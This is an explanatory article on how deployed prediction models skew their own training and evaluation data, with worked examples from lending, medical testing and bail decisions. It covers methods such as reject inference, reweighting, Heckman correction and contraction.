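# Feedback loops and selection bias in deployed machine-learning systems

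## How a deployed model comes to select its own data

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past examples and that makes predictions about new cases. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. Police departments have used them to decide where officers patrol, and video sites use them to pick the next clip. In each setting, acting on the prediction affects what gets recorded. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it makes the loan. Engineers may later use those records to train a new version of the model or to check how well the old version works. The system then contains a feedback loop, because the model's outputs have affected the data used to train or evaluate it or its successor.

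Credit statisticians have studied the problem since at least the early 1990s under the name "reject inference", which means estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. Web companies encountered it in advertising. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the system that placed advertisements on the results pages of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A model estimated the chance of a click on each advertisement, and those estimates helped decide which advertisements appeared. The estimates therefore also affected which clicks could occur and what data the next model would learn from. More recent research studies performative prediction, in which a prediction causally influences the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to a 2020 paper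 by Perdomo and colleagues.

### Once round the loop

Supervised learning, the standard method for building these models, starts from examples with known answers, such as records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. Its usual guarantees assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that every example has a known answer, and that future cases will come from the same distribution. They also assume that the model doesn't influence any of this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out that actions based on predictions can break the assumption of a fixed distribution. Loan applications also pose problems for the other assumptions.

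When someone applies for a loan, the model first estimates their chance of default from their income, debts and payment history. That estimate is trustworthy if the applicant resembles the people in the training data. But if the lender trained the model on borrowers it had earlier approved, the data cover only the kinds of people who used to get loans. All kinds of people apply, so from the first day the model also scores applicants unlike those in its training data.

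In the simplest form of decision, which Baumann (2025) sets out in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, the decision-maker compares the prediction with a threshold and acts accordingly, before anyone knows the true outcome. A credit score determines whether an applicant gets a loan and at what price, and the price may affect whether the borrower repays. Supervised learning leaves out this kind of influence and treats a prediction like a weather forecast, which has no effect on whether it rains.

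Months later, the lender records whether each approved borrower repaid or defaulted. Declined applicants have no outcome to record, so the assumption that every example has a known outcome also fails. The missing outcomes are concentrated among applicants the model rated as high risk.

Finally, the lender adds the new records to the old ones, fits a new model and tests it on held-out records. The records are no longer independent draws from the population of applicants, because last year's model helped to choose them. Bottou and colleagues use the term "isolation assumption" for the idea that the outcome of one trial does not affect the others, and they warn that it holds only up to a point and needs constant scrutiny. A held-out test set gives little protection against this selection bias, because its records were selected in the same way as the training records.

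*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated this cycle for 500 rounds. In each round, a lender scored new artificial applicants from an unchanging population, accepted those with low predicted risk, observed their repayment and retrained its model on everyone accepted so far. Among the applicants the model ranked as safest, the share of bad loans was about 1.4 per cent when the model was tested on previously accepted applicants, but about 21 per cent when it was tested on a representative sample of all applicants.

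### Cases, actions and policies

Stating these problems exactly requires some notation, adapted here from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) with minor changes to the symbols. A case x is everything on record about a person and the circumstances when a decision is due. An action a is what the decision-maker does, such as approving or declining a loan, patrolling an area or not, or showing one video rather than another. The outcome, or reward, is r. For a lender, r might be 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not.

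A policy, written π(a | x), gives the probability of each action a in each case x. A strict threshold rule is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The logging policy, π₀, is the one that was running when the data were collected. The target policy, π, is the new policy being evaluated. The log is a list of triples (xᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ). The propensity of entry i is π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ), the probability with which the logging policy took the recorded action in that case.

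Every case also has outcomes that nobody sees. Write r(a) for the outcome that would follow if the decision-maker took action a. An applicant has one potential outcome under a loan at 10 per cent interest and perhaps another under a loan at 30 per cent, and the log contains at most one of them. The value of a policy is the average outcome it would produce if it made all the decisions:

V(π) = E[r(A)], where A follows π(a | x) and x ranges over the population.

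Estimating V(π) from a log that π₀ produced is called off-policy evaluation, and it needs some conditions. The recorded outcome must be the potential outcome of the recorded action, which requires that one person's outcome does not depend on the actions taken towards others. Douglas and colleagues note that social networks may violate this. The choice of action must also have no connection with the potential outcomes beyond what x explains, a condition that fails when decision-makers act on reasons missing from the data. The remaining condition is overlap, which *DOLCE* (2025) gives in its usual form:

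if π(a | x) > 0, then π₀(a | x) > 0.

The logging policy must have given some chance to every action that the target policy might take, a condition called overlap, and its decisions must not have depended on reasons missing from the log. If these conditions hold, an analyst can reweight the log by its propensities to estimate the target policy's value. Anyone who knows the logging policy can check overlap directly, but hidden reasons are harder to check for because the log omits them.

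### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 600. Of the 600 borrowers, 30 (5 per cent) default. Of the 400 applicants it declines, 80 (20 per cent) would have defaulted on the same loan. The default rate among all applicants would therefore have been 11 per cent, but the lender's records show only the 5 per cent rate among those it approved.

The 5 per cent default rate correctly describes approved borrowers, but it is a mistake to apply it to all applicants. A manager who proposes to approve everybody, and budgets for 50 defaults in the next thousand loans, will get about 110. Overlap fails because the manager's target policy approves every applicant with probability 1, while the logging policy gave 400 past applicants a probability of 0. A lender with a hundred times as many applicants would have the same 5 per cent on file, only with a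 smaller margin of error. To recover the 20 per cent default rate among declined applicants, a lender would need outside information, an assumption about them, or some loans to them. If the lender had approved one in ten of the 400 by lottery, it would have made 40 more loans and could have expected about eight defaults.

The gap can be larger than this in practice. Kozodoi and colleagues obtained data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have rejected, and 66 per cent of these loans went bad, meaning that the customer fell at least three consecutive months behind on payments. Among the 39,579 applications it had accepted as usual, the figure was 39 per cent.

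The lender may also set prices. Suppose the model scores 200 of the lender's 600 borrowers as somewhat riskier. At the standard interest rate, 14 of them (7 per cent) would default. The lender charges them a higher rate, which strains their budgets, and 19 (9.5 per cent) default instead. The lender has recorded the outcomes of all 200 loans, but its higher rate caused five of the defaults. An analyst who compares the model's original estimate of 7 per cent with the recorded 9.5 per cent will conclude that the model was too optimistic. A model retrained on these records without the interest rate as an input will score similar borrowers as even riskier, making the higher rate look justified.

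Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender might deal with this by predicting default conditional on the interest rate. That helps only if similar borrowers have received different rates. If the score alone determines the rate, the log contains nobody from the riskier group who received the standard rate, and the problem is again a lack of overlap.

Two randomised experiments in consumer credit measure how strongly loan terms affect default. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment in which a Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 cardholders to different terms for 26 months, with annual interest rates from 15 to 45 per cent. Moving from the highest rate to the lowest reduced default by 2.5 percentage points, against a base of 19 per cent, and had no effect on the newest borrowers. Regulators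 at the Mexican central bank had predicted a reduction of 8.6 points. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2016) attributes roughly 13 to 21 per cent of default to moral hazard, here the effect of the contract's terms on borrowers' effort to repay. In the Mexican data, even a very large change in the interest rate had only a modest effect on default. The 27-point gap at Monedo is much larger. The two lenders served different markets, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to think that in lending, unobserved outcomes can matter more than the effect of price on default.

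### Missing outcomes, altered outcomes, altered populations

In this example, outcomes are missing for the 400 declined applicants and altered for five of the 200 borrowers on the higher rate. Better record-keeping would fix neither problem, though the altered outcomes are harder to notice because the file looks complete.

A third fault arises when the model's decisions change who applies or the inputs that describe them. Suppose that half of the declined applicants do not try again next year and that people resembling the approved group take their places. The new thousand contains 800 people with a 5 per cent risk and 200 with a 20 per cent risk, which gives 80 defaults if all of them get loans. The applicants' underlying rate has fallen from 11 to 8 per cent, although no individual has become less likely to default. The inputs can also change while the applicants stay the same, for example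 if people open extra credit lines because they heard that these improve their chances of approval. Granting loans by lottery among this year's applicants would show how the declined ones handle a loan, but not how people who had stopped applying would.

All of this differs from ordinary drift, in which the world changes for reasons unconnected with the model. For a lender, a recession is an obvious example. Castellanos and colleagues found that losing a formal job raised a cardholder's chance of default by 7.6 points over the next eighteen months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point change in interest rate over the same period. A wave of layoffs would therefore change a lender's data regardless of its model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls such changes intrinsic drift and those induced by a model performative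 drift. Standard drift detectors flag changes in the data but do not distinguish between the two. Monitoring only the inputs may miss drift altogether. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), which classifies drift by its causal origin, includes cases in which accuracy falls while the distribution of inputs stays the same.

To identify the model's own contribution, Gower-Winter and colleagues replace its predictions for some cases with a fixed pattern that switches at set intervals, then check whether the mix of incoming cases follows the switches. The method worked on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, with false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs. No such test would detect the bias from missing outcomes, because it can arise without any change over time. In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the population did not change, but the records were still badly unrepresentative.

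A censored outcome here means one that went unrecorded because of the decision taken. This also differs from right-censoring in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. In right-censoring, the investigator follows a subject for a while and then stops observing them, perhaps because the study ends. A loan that has run for eight months without default is right-censored at eight months, because the time to default, if default ever comes, is longer than that. Survival methods can use this partial information, provided that the end of observation carries no further information about the risk. A declined applicant provides no such lower bound, since no loan began. Both kinds of gap can occur in one portfolio.

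### Five kinds of feedback loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) classify feedback loops more finely in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They borrow from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time, and draw the path from population to decision as a chain of blocks. The chain is an open loop if the decision doesn't feed back into any of the blocks. If it does, the loop is closed, and its type depends on which block the decision affects. Their examples come from a review of 24 papers on fairness in automated decisions, and they acknowledge that the blocks could be divided further. The last column of the table places each loop under one of the three faults: missing outcomes, altered outcomes, or an altered population or set of inputs.

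| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from lending | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who arrives as a case | People from a group with many refusals stop applying | Altered population or inputs |
| Individual | The person's real attributes | A loan changes the borrower's actual creditworthiness | Altered population or inputs |
| Feature | The measured description of the person | Repayment raises the borrower's credit score | Altered population or inputs |
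| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | Only approved loans yield repayment records | Missing outcomes |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Altered outcomes |

The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. A student who learns more mathematics to meet a college's admission rule changes a real attribute, which is the individual loop, while one who takes coaching for the entrance test may change only the score, which is the feature loop. Pagan and colleagues call both loops adversarial when people react strategically to the rule in this way. The outcome loop closes only if somebody later uses the altered outcome, for instance to retrain the model.

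They link both the sampling loop and the ML model loop to representation bias, because both leave a dataset that does not match the population. This grouping is reasonable for describing the dataset, but repairing it requires treating the two loops separately, since a lender can approve some of the applicants it would have declined but cannot lend to people who never apply.

Several loops can operate at once, and all five can occur in lending. A loop can make matters worse or better. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system for 1,000 users in two groups, one less interested in the recommended item than the other. Under a sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and the group already in the majority supplied more of the newcomers. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. Under a feature loop, the system initially underestimated one group's interest,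 but the error disappeared as new clicks updated its measurements.

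## Selective labels: outcomes seen only where a decision allowed them

A dataset has selective labels if it contains outcomes only for cases that received a particular decision. Loan records are one example. Hospital test results are another, since they exist only for patients a doctor chose to test. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues about bail, where nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

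*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing outcomes that exist but are hidden from those that never occur. An untested patient either has cancer or does not, and a later scan may show which. A declined applicant has no repayment history to find, so the lender can only estimate how that person would have repaid.

Whether an analyst can correct for the gaps depends on what lay behind the decisions. Let a = 1 stand for the decision that reveals the outcome, such as approving or testing, and let y be 1 for a default or a disease and 0 otherwise. Selection depends only on recorded features if

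P(a = 1 | x, y) = P(a = 1 | x).

Among applicants with the same record x, those who would default are then as likely to get a loan as those who would repay. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random", even though the decisions may follow a strict rule. If an unobserved confounder, something absent from the data, affected both the decision and the outcome, the equation fails and the outcomes are "missing not at random".

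### Decisions that the record explains

Suppose 500 of 1,000 loan applicants have a steady job. An officer approves 400 of them, and 20 of those 400 (5 per cent) default. The officer approves only 100 of the 500 applicants without a steady job, and 20 of those 100 (20 per cent) default. The default rate among all approved borrowers is 40 in 500, or 8 per cent.

If nothing else that bears on repayment influenced the officer, the 100 approved applicants without a job can stand in for all 500. Each of them counts five times, and each approved applicant with a job counts 1.25 times. That gives 100 + 25 = 125 defaults per 1,000, or 12.5 per cent, which is the rate the lender would see if it approved everybody. In general,

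E[y] = E[a · y / π₀(1 | x)],

where π₀(1 | x) is the propensity of the revealing decision. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that a model such as logistic regression may need no such correction in training, because selection on the record leaves the default rate at each x unchanged. Testing the model still requires one, since its average error over approved borrowers differs from its average error over all applicants.

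The formula fails wherever the propensity is zero, and in practice meeting one of its two conditions makes the other harder to meet. If a lender follows its scorecard strictly, the record fully explains its decisions, but applicants below the threshold have no chance of a loan. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports that the lowest credit score among loans funded in 2014 at Lending Club, an American online lender, was 662, and that 66 per cent of declined applications had lower scores. A loan officer who approves one applicant and declines another with the same record provides overlap, but unless the choice was random, whatever determined it may also be related to repayment.

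Without overlap, retraining can go badly wrong even if the population never changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which everyone would repay and nine in ten applicants share a trait. The model has a single weight, which can only favour people without the trait. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero. But once the weight exceeds zero, the lender approves only people without the trait and sees them all repay, so the next retraining raises the weight to its upper limit. The model is unrealistically crude, so the example shows how large the error can get but not how large it usually is.

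Their remedy keeps the declined applicants in the training data. The analyst sets lower and upper limits on each one's chance of repaying, then trains the model to minimise its error under roughly the worst case within those limits. This bounds how far the model can be from the one that full data would give, and the bound shrinks as the limits tighten or the lender declines fewer people. In their lending simulation, the method came close to retraining with every outcome known.

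*Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) shows that learning theory's usual bounds on a model's error on new cases fail when earlier decisions filter the data, and derives bounds that account for this filtering. Accepting some cases that the model would reject tightens the new bounds, but those cases bring losses.

### Decisions that rest on a hidden reason

Suppose a loan officer interviews 1,000 applicants with identical records, approves 500 and declines 500. Of those approved, 50 (10 per cent) default, while 150 (30 per cent) of those declined would have defaulted if approved. The rates differ because the officer noticed something in the interviews that was not recorded in the file.

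A model trained on the approved borrowers predicts a 10 per cent risk for anyone with this record. The lender dismisses the officer and lets the model approve all 1,000 applicants in the next, similar batch. It expects 100 defaults and gets 200. Reweighting would not have revealed the error. Half the people with this record got loans, so overlap looks perfect. Each applicant had a propensity of one half, so each approved borrower counts twice, and the estimate is again 100 defaults per 1,000.

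More such applicants would again only narrow the margin of error. If a second officer's impressions had no bearing on repayment, the applicants that officer declined would also have defaulted at 10 per cent. The two officers' files would be identical, so no calculation on them could tell the officers apart, however many applicants they covered. Yet approving everyone would produce 200 defaults in the first officer's case and 100 in the second's.

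The same ambiguity can reverse a comparison between two models. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) considers a group of people with identical records. Outcomes are known for a quarter of them, split evenly between 0 and 1. One model always predicts 0 and the other always 1, so they perform equally well on the known outcomes. But the first model is far better if every hidden outcome is 0, and the second is far better if every hidden outcome is 1.

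An analyst can still calculate a range for the default rate if all 1,000 applicants were approved. With no assumptions, it runs from 5 per cent, if every declined applicant would repay, to 55 per cent, if every one would default. Mansouri narrows such ranges with a number Γ, which limits how far the odds of the outcome may differ between hidden and observed cases with the same record. If the odds may differ by a factor of up to 2, the range in the officer example is 7.6 to 14.1 per cent, which excludes the true figure of 20. A factor of 4 gives 6.4 to 20.4 per cent. The true factor is about 3.9, but the analyst cannot estimate it from the lender's file.

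Outcomes of a different kind do narrow the range. Mansouri hid known loan repayments and then revealed about 16 per cent of them, choosing those that would resolve the most ambiguity about a model's large errors. This removed a median of 61 per cent of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16 per cent when the repayments to reveal were chosen at random.

Hidden reasons can arise in ordinary ways. Kozodoi and colleagues mention staff who overrule a scorecard because of a court judgment missing from the model's inputs, and a lender that must stop using a feature because of privacy rules. Both leave traces in the organisation, so asking how people made past decisions can reveal more than any statistical test on the outcomes.

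### Filling in the declined applicants

Reject inference usually gives declined applicants invented outcomes and adds them to the training data. The simplest version labels them all as defaulters. Hard cutoff augmentation scores them with the model trained on approved borrowers and labels those above some risk level as defaulters. In the officer example this would repeat the mistake, because that model gives the declined applicants a 10 per cent risk too. Parceling sorts applicants into bands by score and assigns defaults at random within each band, at a rate that the analyst can raise for declined applicants. Tripling the rate would give exactly the right result in the officer example, but the analyst would have to know that factor beforehand.

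The economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate the effect of hidden reasons instead of guessing it. His 1979 model has two equations. The lender approves an applicant if xγ + u > 0, and the outcome, in its original form a continuous quantity such as the loss on a loan, is xβ + ε. Here u and ε stand for everything unrecorded. Heckman assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution, with the variance of u set to 1 and a covariance c between the two. Among approved applicants, the average outcome is then

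xβ + c · λ(xγ), where λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z),

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The term λ is large for people whose record made approval unlikely. If such a person got a loan anyway, the officer probably saw something in their favour. The analyst estimates γ from all applications, calculates λ for each borrower, and includes it as an extra input when fitting the outcome. Leaving the term out again at prediction time gives an estimate for applicants in general.

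In the officer example, everyone has the same record and therefore the same λ, so the correction cannot be separated from the baseline risk and the method does not help. With varied records the method can work, but λ is calculated from the same features as the rest of the prediction and differs only in its curved shape, which comes from the normality assumption. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, therefore describe the unconstrained model as only weakly identified. To address this, analysts look for something that affects approval but not repayment.

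Testing any of these methods requires outcomes for people whom the lender would normally decline. Kozodoi and colleagues had these outcomes from loans that Monedo approved at random. They trained models on the company's ordinary records, with 2,409 features per application, and tested them on the random sample. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one. It also gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepted only the applicants the model scored as safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 per cent.

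| Method | What it assumes | AUC | Bad loans among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore declined applicants | The record explains approval | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaulters | Every declined applicant would default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | The current model holds for declined applicants | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | The analyst knows how much riskier they are | 0.804 | 24.0% |
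| Reweighting | The record explains approval, with overlap | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman, two-step | Unrecorded factors are jointly normal | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | The model can label a selected few correctly | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the corrections hardly improved on making no correction. The researchers' own method did best because it labels only a small, filtered set of declined applicants, and the errors from inventing labels for all of them outweighed the benefit. Monedo approved applicants automatically, so unrecorded reasons probably had little effect on its decisions, and the comparison is weak evidence about lenders whose staff use their judgment. In a simulation where staff overruled the scorecard using a feature it lacked, Heckman's model did better than the new method when staff changed more than about 20 per cent of decisions, but very badly when they changed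 few.

Kozodoi and colleagues gained more from correcting the evaluation than from correcting the training. They added declined applicants to the test set, repeatedly drew an outcome for each one from the applicant's estimated probability of default, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error in predicting the model's true AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. A biased scorecard produced the probabilities, but in their simulations even poor estimates were better than leaving the declined applicants out.

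Bücker warns about methods that try to infer the hidden reasons for a lender's decisions from its own files. These methods rely on a shadow variable, which has to predict repayment but have no effect on approval once the applicant's other features and true creditworthiness are taken into account. Bücker re-examined a 2013 analysis he had co-written of 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The original analysis used months at the current address as its shadow variable, but this barely predicted default, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a customary minimum of 10. The published estimate implied that the odds of approval were about 939 times as high for a good risk as for a bad risk with the same record. Bücker's 95 per cent range runs from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times, and he does not claim that even this range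 has exact coverage.

The bank would have had the same problem with any other variable. A scorecard built to predict default uses whatever helps predict it, so any feature informative enough to serve as a shadow variable has already influenced approval. Bücker proves this for lenders that approve applicants by the best-predicting score, and also finds no usable shadow variable at Lending Club.

Credit specialists still disagree about whether reject inference helps. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some attribute any benefit to chance while others expect moderate gains. The Monedo results fit the second view, but only for a well-chosen method. Reject inference may also be risky when models are retrained. Bücker cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) as finding that, over repeated rounds, it can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases that a model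 finds, collapses.

### Patients nobody tested

Medical records often don't show which outcomes are missing. If a hospital defines an illness by a laboratory result, untested patients are recorded as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies "disparate censorship", in which untested patients are recorded this way and doctors test some groups more readily than others. Suppose 10 per cent of patients in each of two groups are ill, and doctors test 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other without regard to who is ill. The records will show illness rates of 6 and 3 per cent. A model trained on these records will predict a lower rate of illness in the second group, and if doctors use it to allocate tests, that group will get even fewer.

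Training only on tested patients avoids the false negatives. It gives the right answer in the long run if the record explains who got a test, which Chang and Wiens assume. With limited data, however, the model has to extrapolate to kinds of patients whom doctors rarely test. Their algorithm therefore uses everyone:

1. It trains a first illness model on tested patients, and a second model that estimates each patient's chance of getting a test.
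2. It keeps the real results of tested patients and gives each untested patient the illness model's current probability as a provisional label.
3. It refits the illness model to these labels, with a penalty if the predicted chance of illness times the chance of a test disagrees with the original record.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the predictions settle.

The penalty lowers the predicted risk for untested patients, most strongly for those who were likely to be tested. This offsets the tendency to overestimate risk in groups that doctors test often. If a patient had no chance of being tested, the penalty has no effect and the algorithm learns nothing about that patient.

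Chang and Wiens simulated a population in which doctors tested a quarter of the people and tested the healthier group twice as often. The median AUC was 0.657 when untested people were treated as healthy, 0.787 with their algorithm, and 0.815 when training on tested people alone. But their algorithm's performance varied less across different simulated illnesses, with a worst AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training on tested people alone. They also used hospital records of 5,301 patients, about 90 per cent of whom had a blood culture, the test for sepsis. After hiding results according to invented testing policies, they obtained a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 from training on every result. They found that training on tested patients alone is enough when doctors test most people.

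Doctors also act on unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks. In Balachandar and colleagues' model, a patient's risk therefore depends on both recorded features and an unrecorded term. The chance of a test rises with that risk but may also depend on other factors, such as access to care. Heckman's model is a special case of this one. Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints from medical knowledge to pin down the model's estimates. A prevalence constraint fixes the share of the whole population that has the disease. Under an expertise constraint, certain features affect testing only through risk. A patient's height, for instance, should not otherwise affect whether she gets a cancer test.

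In the officer example, suppose the lender had a prevalence constraint, such as knowing that the overall default rate was 20 per cent. It could then work out that the declined half would default at 30 per cent, but not which of those applicants would default.

Balachandar and colleagues applied the method to 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Over ten years, 51 per cent had a mammogram, and 3 per cent of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2 per cent from published statistics, which implies a rate of roughly 1 per cent among untested women. Without this prevalence constraint, the model's inferences were less plausible. The fitted model's risk estimates predicted cancer diagnoses. On synthetic data, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and accurate.

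The result depends heavily on the outside figure. If the true overall rate among these women were 2.5 per cent instead of 2, the implied rate among the untested would double to about 2 per cent. UK Biobank participants volunteered, and *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) cites UK Biobank as an example of a group that may not represent the population.

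Sometimes no population statistic exists. For example, when a model predicts recovery from a neurological illness, treatment decisions can determine which patients' recovery is observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients with known outcomes and compares predictions with experts' guesses for the others. A good score on the second group means that the predictions match the guesses of experts who may share the beliefs that guided the treatment.

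### Taking a model to another hospital

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere faces selective labels in the original data and a different mix of patients at home. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate the model's error there before anyone uses it. If L is the model's error on a patient, its average error at the new hospital is

E_old[ (p_new(x) / p_old(x)) · (a / π₀(1 | x)) · L ].

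The first factor adjusts for how common each kind of patient is at the two hospitals, and the second for which patients the old one tested. If patients over 80 are twice as common at the new hospital and the old one tested a quarter of them, each tested patient over 80 counts eight times. Ulichney and Coston recommend a doubly robust estimator, which combines these weights with a prediction of the error.

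They tried it on American intensive-care records, training a model at one hospital and estimating its error at three others with different patients. They simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error, and their estimator had the least bias at all three. Adjusting only for the change of patients overstated the error, and did so more as testing depended more on patients' features. Adjusting only for selective testing worked at the original hospital but gave biased results elsewhere.

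The choice of method again mattered with real laboratory results. For a blood marker of heart strain, adjusting only for selective testing gave a much lower estimated error at two hospitals than the combined method did. Nobody can check which estimate is right, because the untested patients have no results.

The calculation assumes that the record explains who got tested and that patients with the same record have the same risk at both hospitals. Neither assumption can be tested with the available data. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor that affected both testing and outcomes, every estimator they tried, including their own, became more biased as the factor grew stronger.

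## Evaluating a model when judges differ in leniency

If decisions rest on reasons that were not recorded, one decision-maker's records cannot show how the rejected cases would have turned out. Records from several decision-makers can show part of this if cases were assigned to them at random. Researchers have developed this idea mainly by studying bail decisions in the United States, where a judge decides whether an arrested defendant goes free or stays in jail until trial. They often study whether released defendants fail to appear in court.

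Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. Each judge then gets a similar mix of defendants, including in traits that judges notice but nobody records. A strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, while a lenient colleague releases 900 of another 1,000. Many of the 300 defendants the strict judge detained are similar to defendants the lenient judge released. The court recorded what the released defendants did, so these outcomes are available without releasing anyone at random.

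### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used this variation to compare an algorithm with human judges. Their method, contraction, starts from the most lenient judge's decisions and makes them stricter:

1. The analyst trains the algorithm on some past cases and keeps others for the test.
2. Among the test cases, the analyst picks out those of the judge with the highest release rate. Say this judge had 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants, of whom 90 failed to appear.
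3. The analyst chooses a release rate for the comparison, say 70 per cent, and uses the algorithm to rank the 900 released defendants by predicted risk.
4. To get from 900 releases to 700, the analyst reclassifies the 200 riskiest as detained. They include 50 of the 90 who failed to appear.
5. That leaves 40 failures in 1,000 cases, a failure rate of 4 per cent.
6. The analyst compares this with judges who really did release about 70 per cent. If the strict judge's 700 released defendants included 63 who failed to appear, that judge's failure rate is 6.3 per cent.

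Every outcome in the calculation comes from the court's records. The analyst only turns releases into detentions, so she never has to guess what a detained defendant would have done if released. For the same reason, the method cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did.

Contraction also uses only a small part of the data. With 1,000 cases on each side, the difference of 23 failures has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 19 either way. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and others have since extended it to immigration detention.

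The 4 per cent figure applies when the lenient judge detains 100 people and the algorithm then picks 200 more. An algorithm acting alone would choose its 300 detainees from all 1,000 defendants. It might choose only 60 of the judge's 100 detainees, along with 240 of the other 900, including 56 of the 90 known failures. It would then release 660 people with 34 known failures, and 40 people whose outcomes are unknown. The total would be between 34 and 74 failures, or 3.4 to 7.4 per cent, a range that includes the strict judge's 6.3 per cent. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, describe the answer from contraction as a single point in the range that the data allow. The range is narrow if the lenient judge detained very few people or if the algorithm would have detained the same ones.

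### The New York City bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied contraction to data on about 758,000 defendants who faced a release decision after arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released nearly three quarters of them, and about 15 per cent of those released failed to appear in court. The algorithm combined many decision trees to predict failure to appear from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

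The researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency and examined which additional defendants the stricter groups detained compared with the most lenient group. These defendants came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If strict judges had simply used a lower risk threshold, the additional detainees would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Choosing whom to detain by predicted risk would have achieved the strictest group's reduction in failures to appear with about half as many additional detentions. Judges also released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

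The study is better known for a policy simulation in which the algorithm makes all the decisions. In the simulation, crime (mostly failure to appear) fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Per 1,000 defendants, that is about 28 fewer failures to appear or about 110 fewer people in jail.

These figures depend on stronger assumptions than the contraction results do. An algorithm that decides every case would release some people whom judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. When they assumed instead that the detained defendants were riskier than their records suggested, the gains shrank but did not disappear. A similar simulation on felony defendants from 40 large urban counties also showed gains, though smaller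 ones. The contraction results are stronger evidence that judges ranked defendants poorly, while the simulation gives a rougher estimate of how much this worsened outcomes.

### Objections to the comparison

New York's judges work shifts in particular courtrooms, so cases are not assigned to them at random. People arrested on a Saturday night may differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges who worked in the same place at similar times, and checked that defendants' predicted risk did not vary with the judge's leniency. This makes a serious imbalance less likely, but the check covers only recorded features. If lawyers could steer defendants with sympathetic but unrecorded circumstances towards lenient judges, the predicted risks might still match.

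Lenient judges may also be more skilful. Suppose a judge of average skill who released 900 people would see 110 failures, while a lenient judge who released the same number sees only 90 because he is better at spotting who will fail. Contraction starts from the 90, so the algorithm gets credit for 20 failures that the judge prevented. Pooling many lenient judges, as the New York study did, reduces the influence of one exceptional judge. It doesn't help if lenient judges as a group are better at assessing people, perhaps because experience has made them both more lenient and more perceptive.

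The outcomes of released defendants provide a partial check on how much hidden information matters. If judges generally use such information well, then among defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by strict judges should fail less often, because strict judges detain more of the dangerous ones. A small difference suggests that hidden information matters little, although it could also arise if strict judges were less perceptive than lenient ones.

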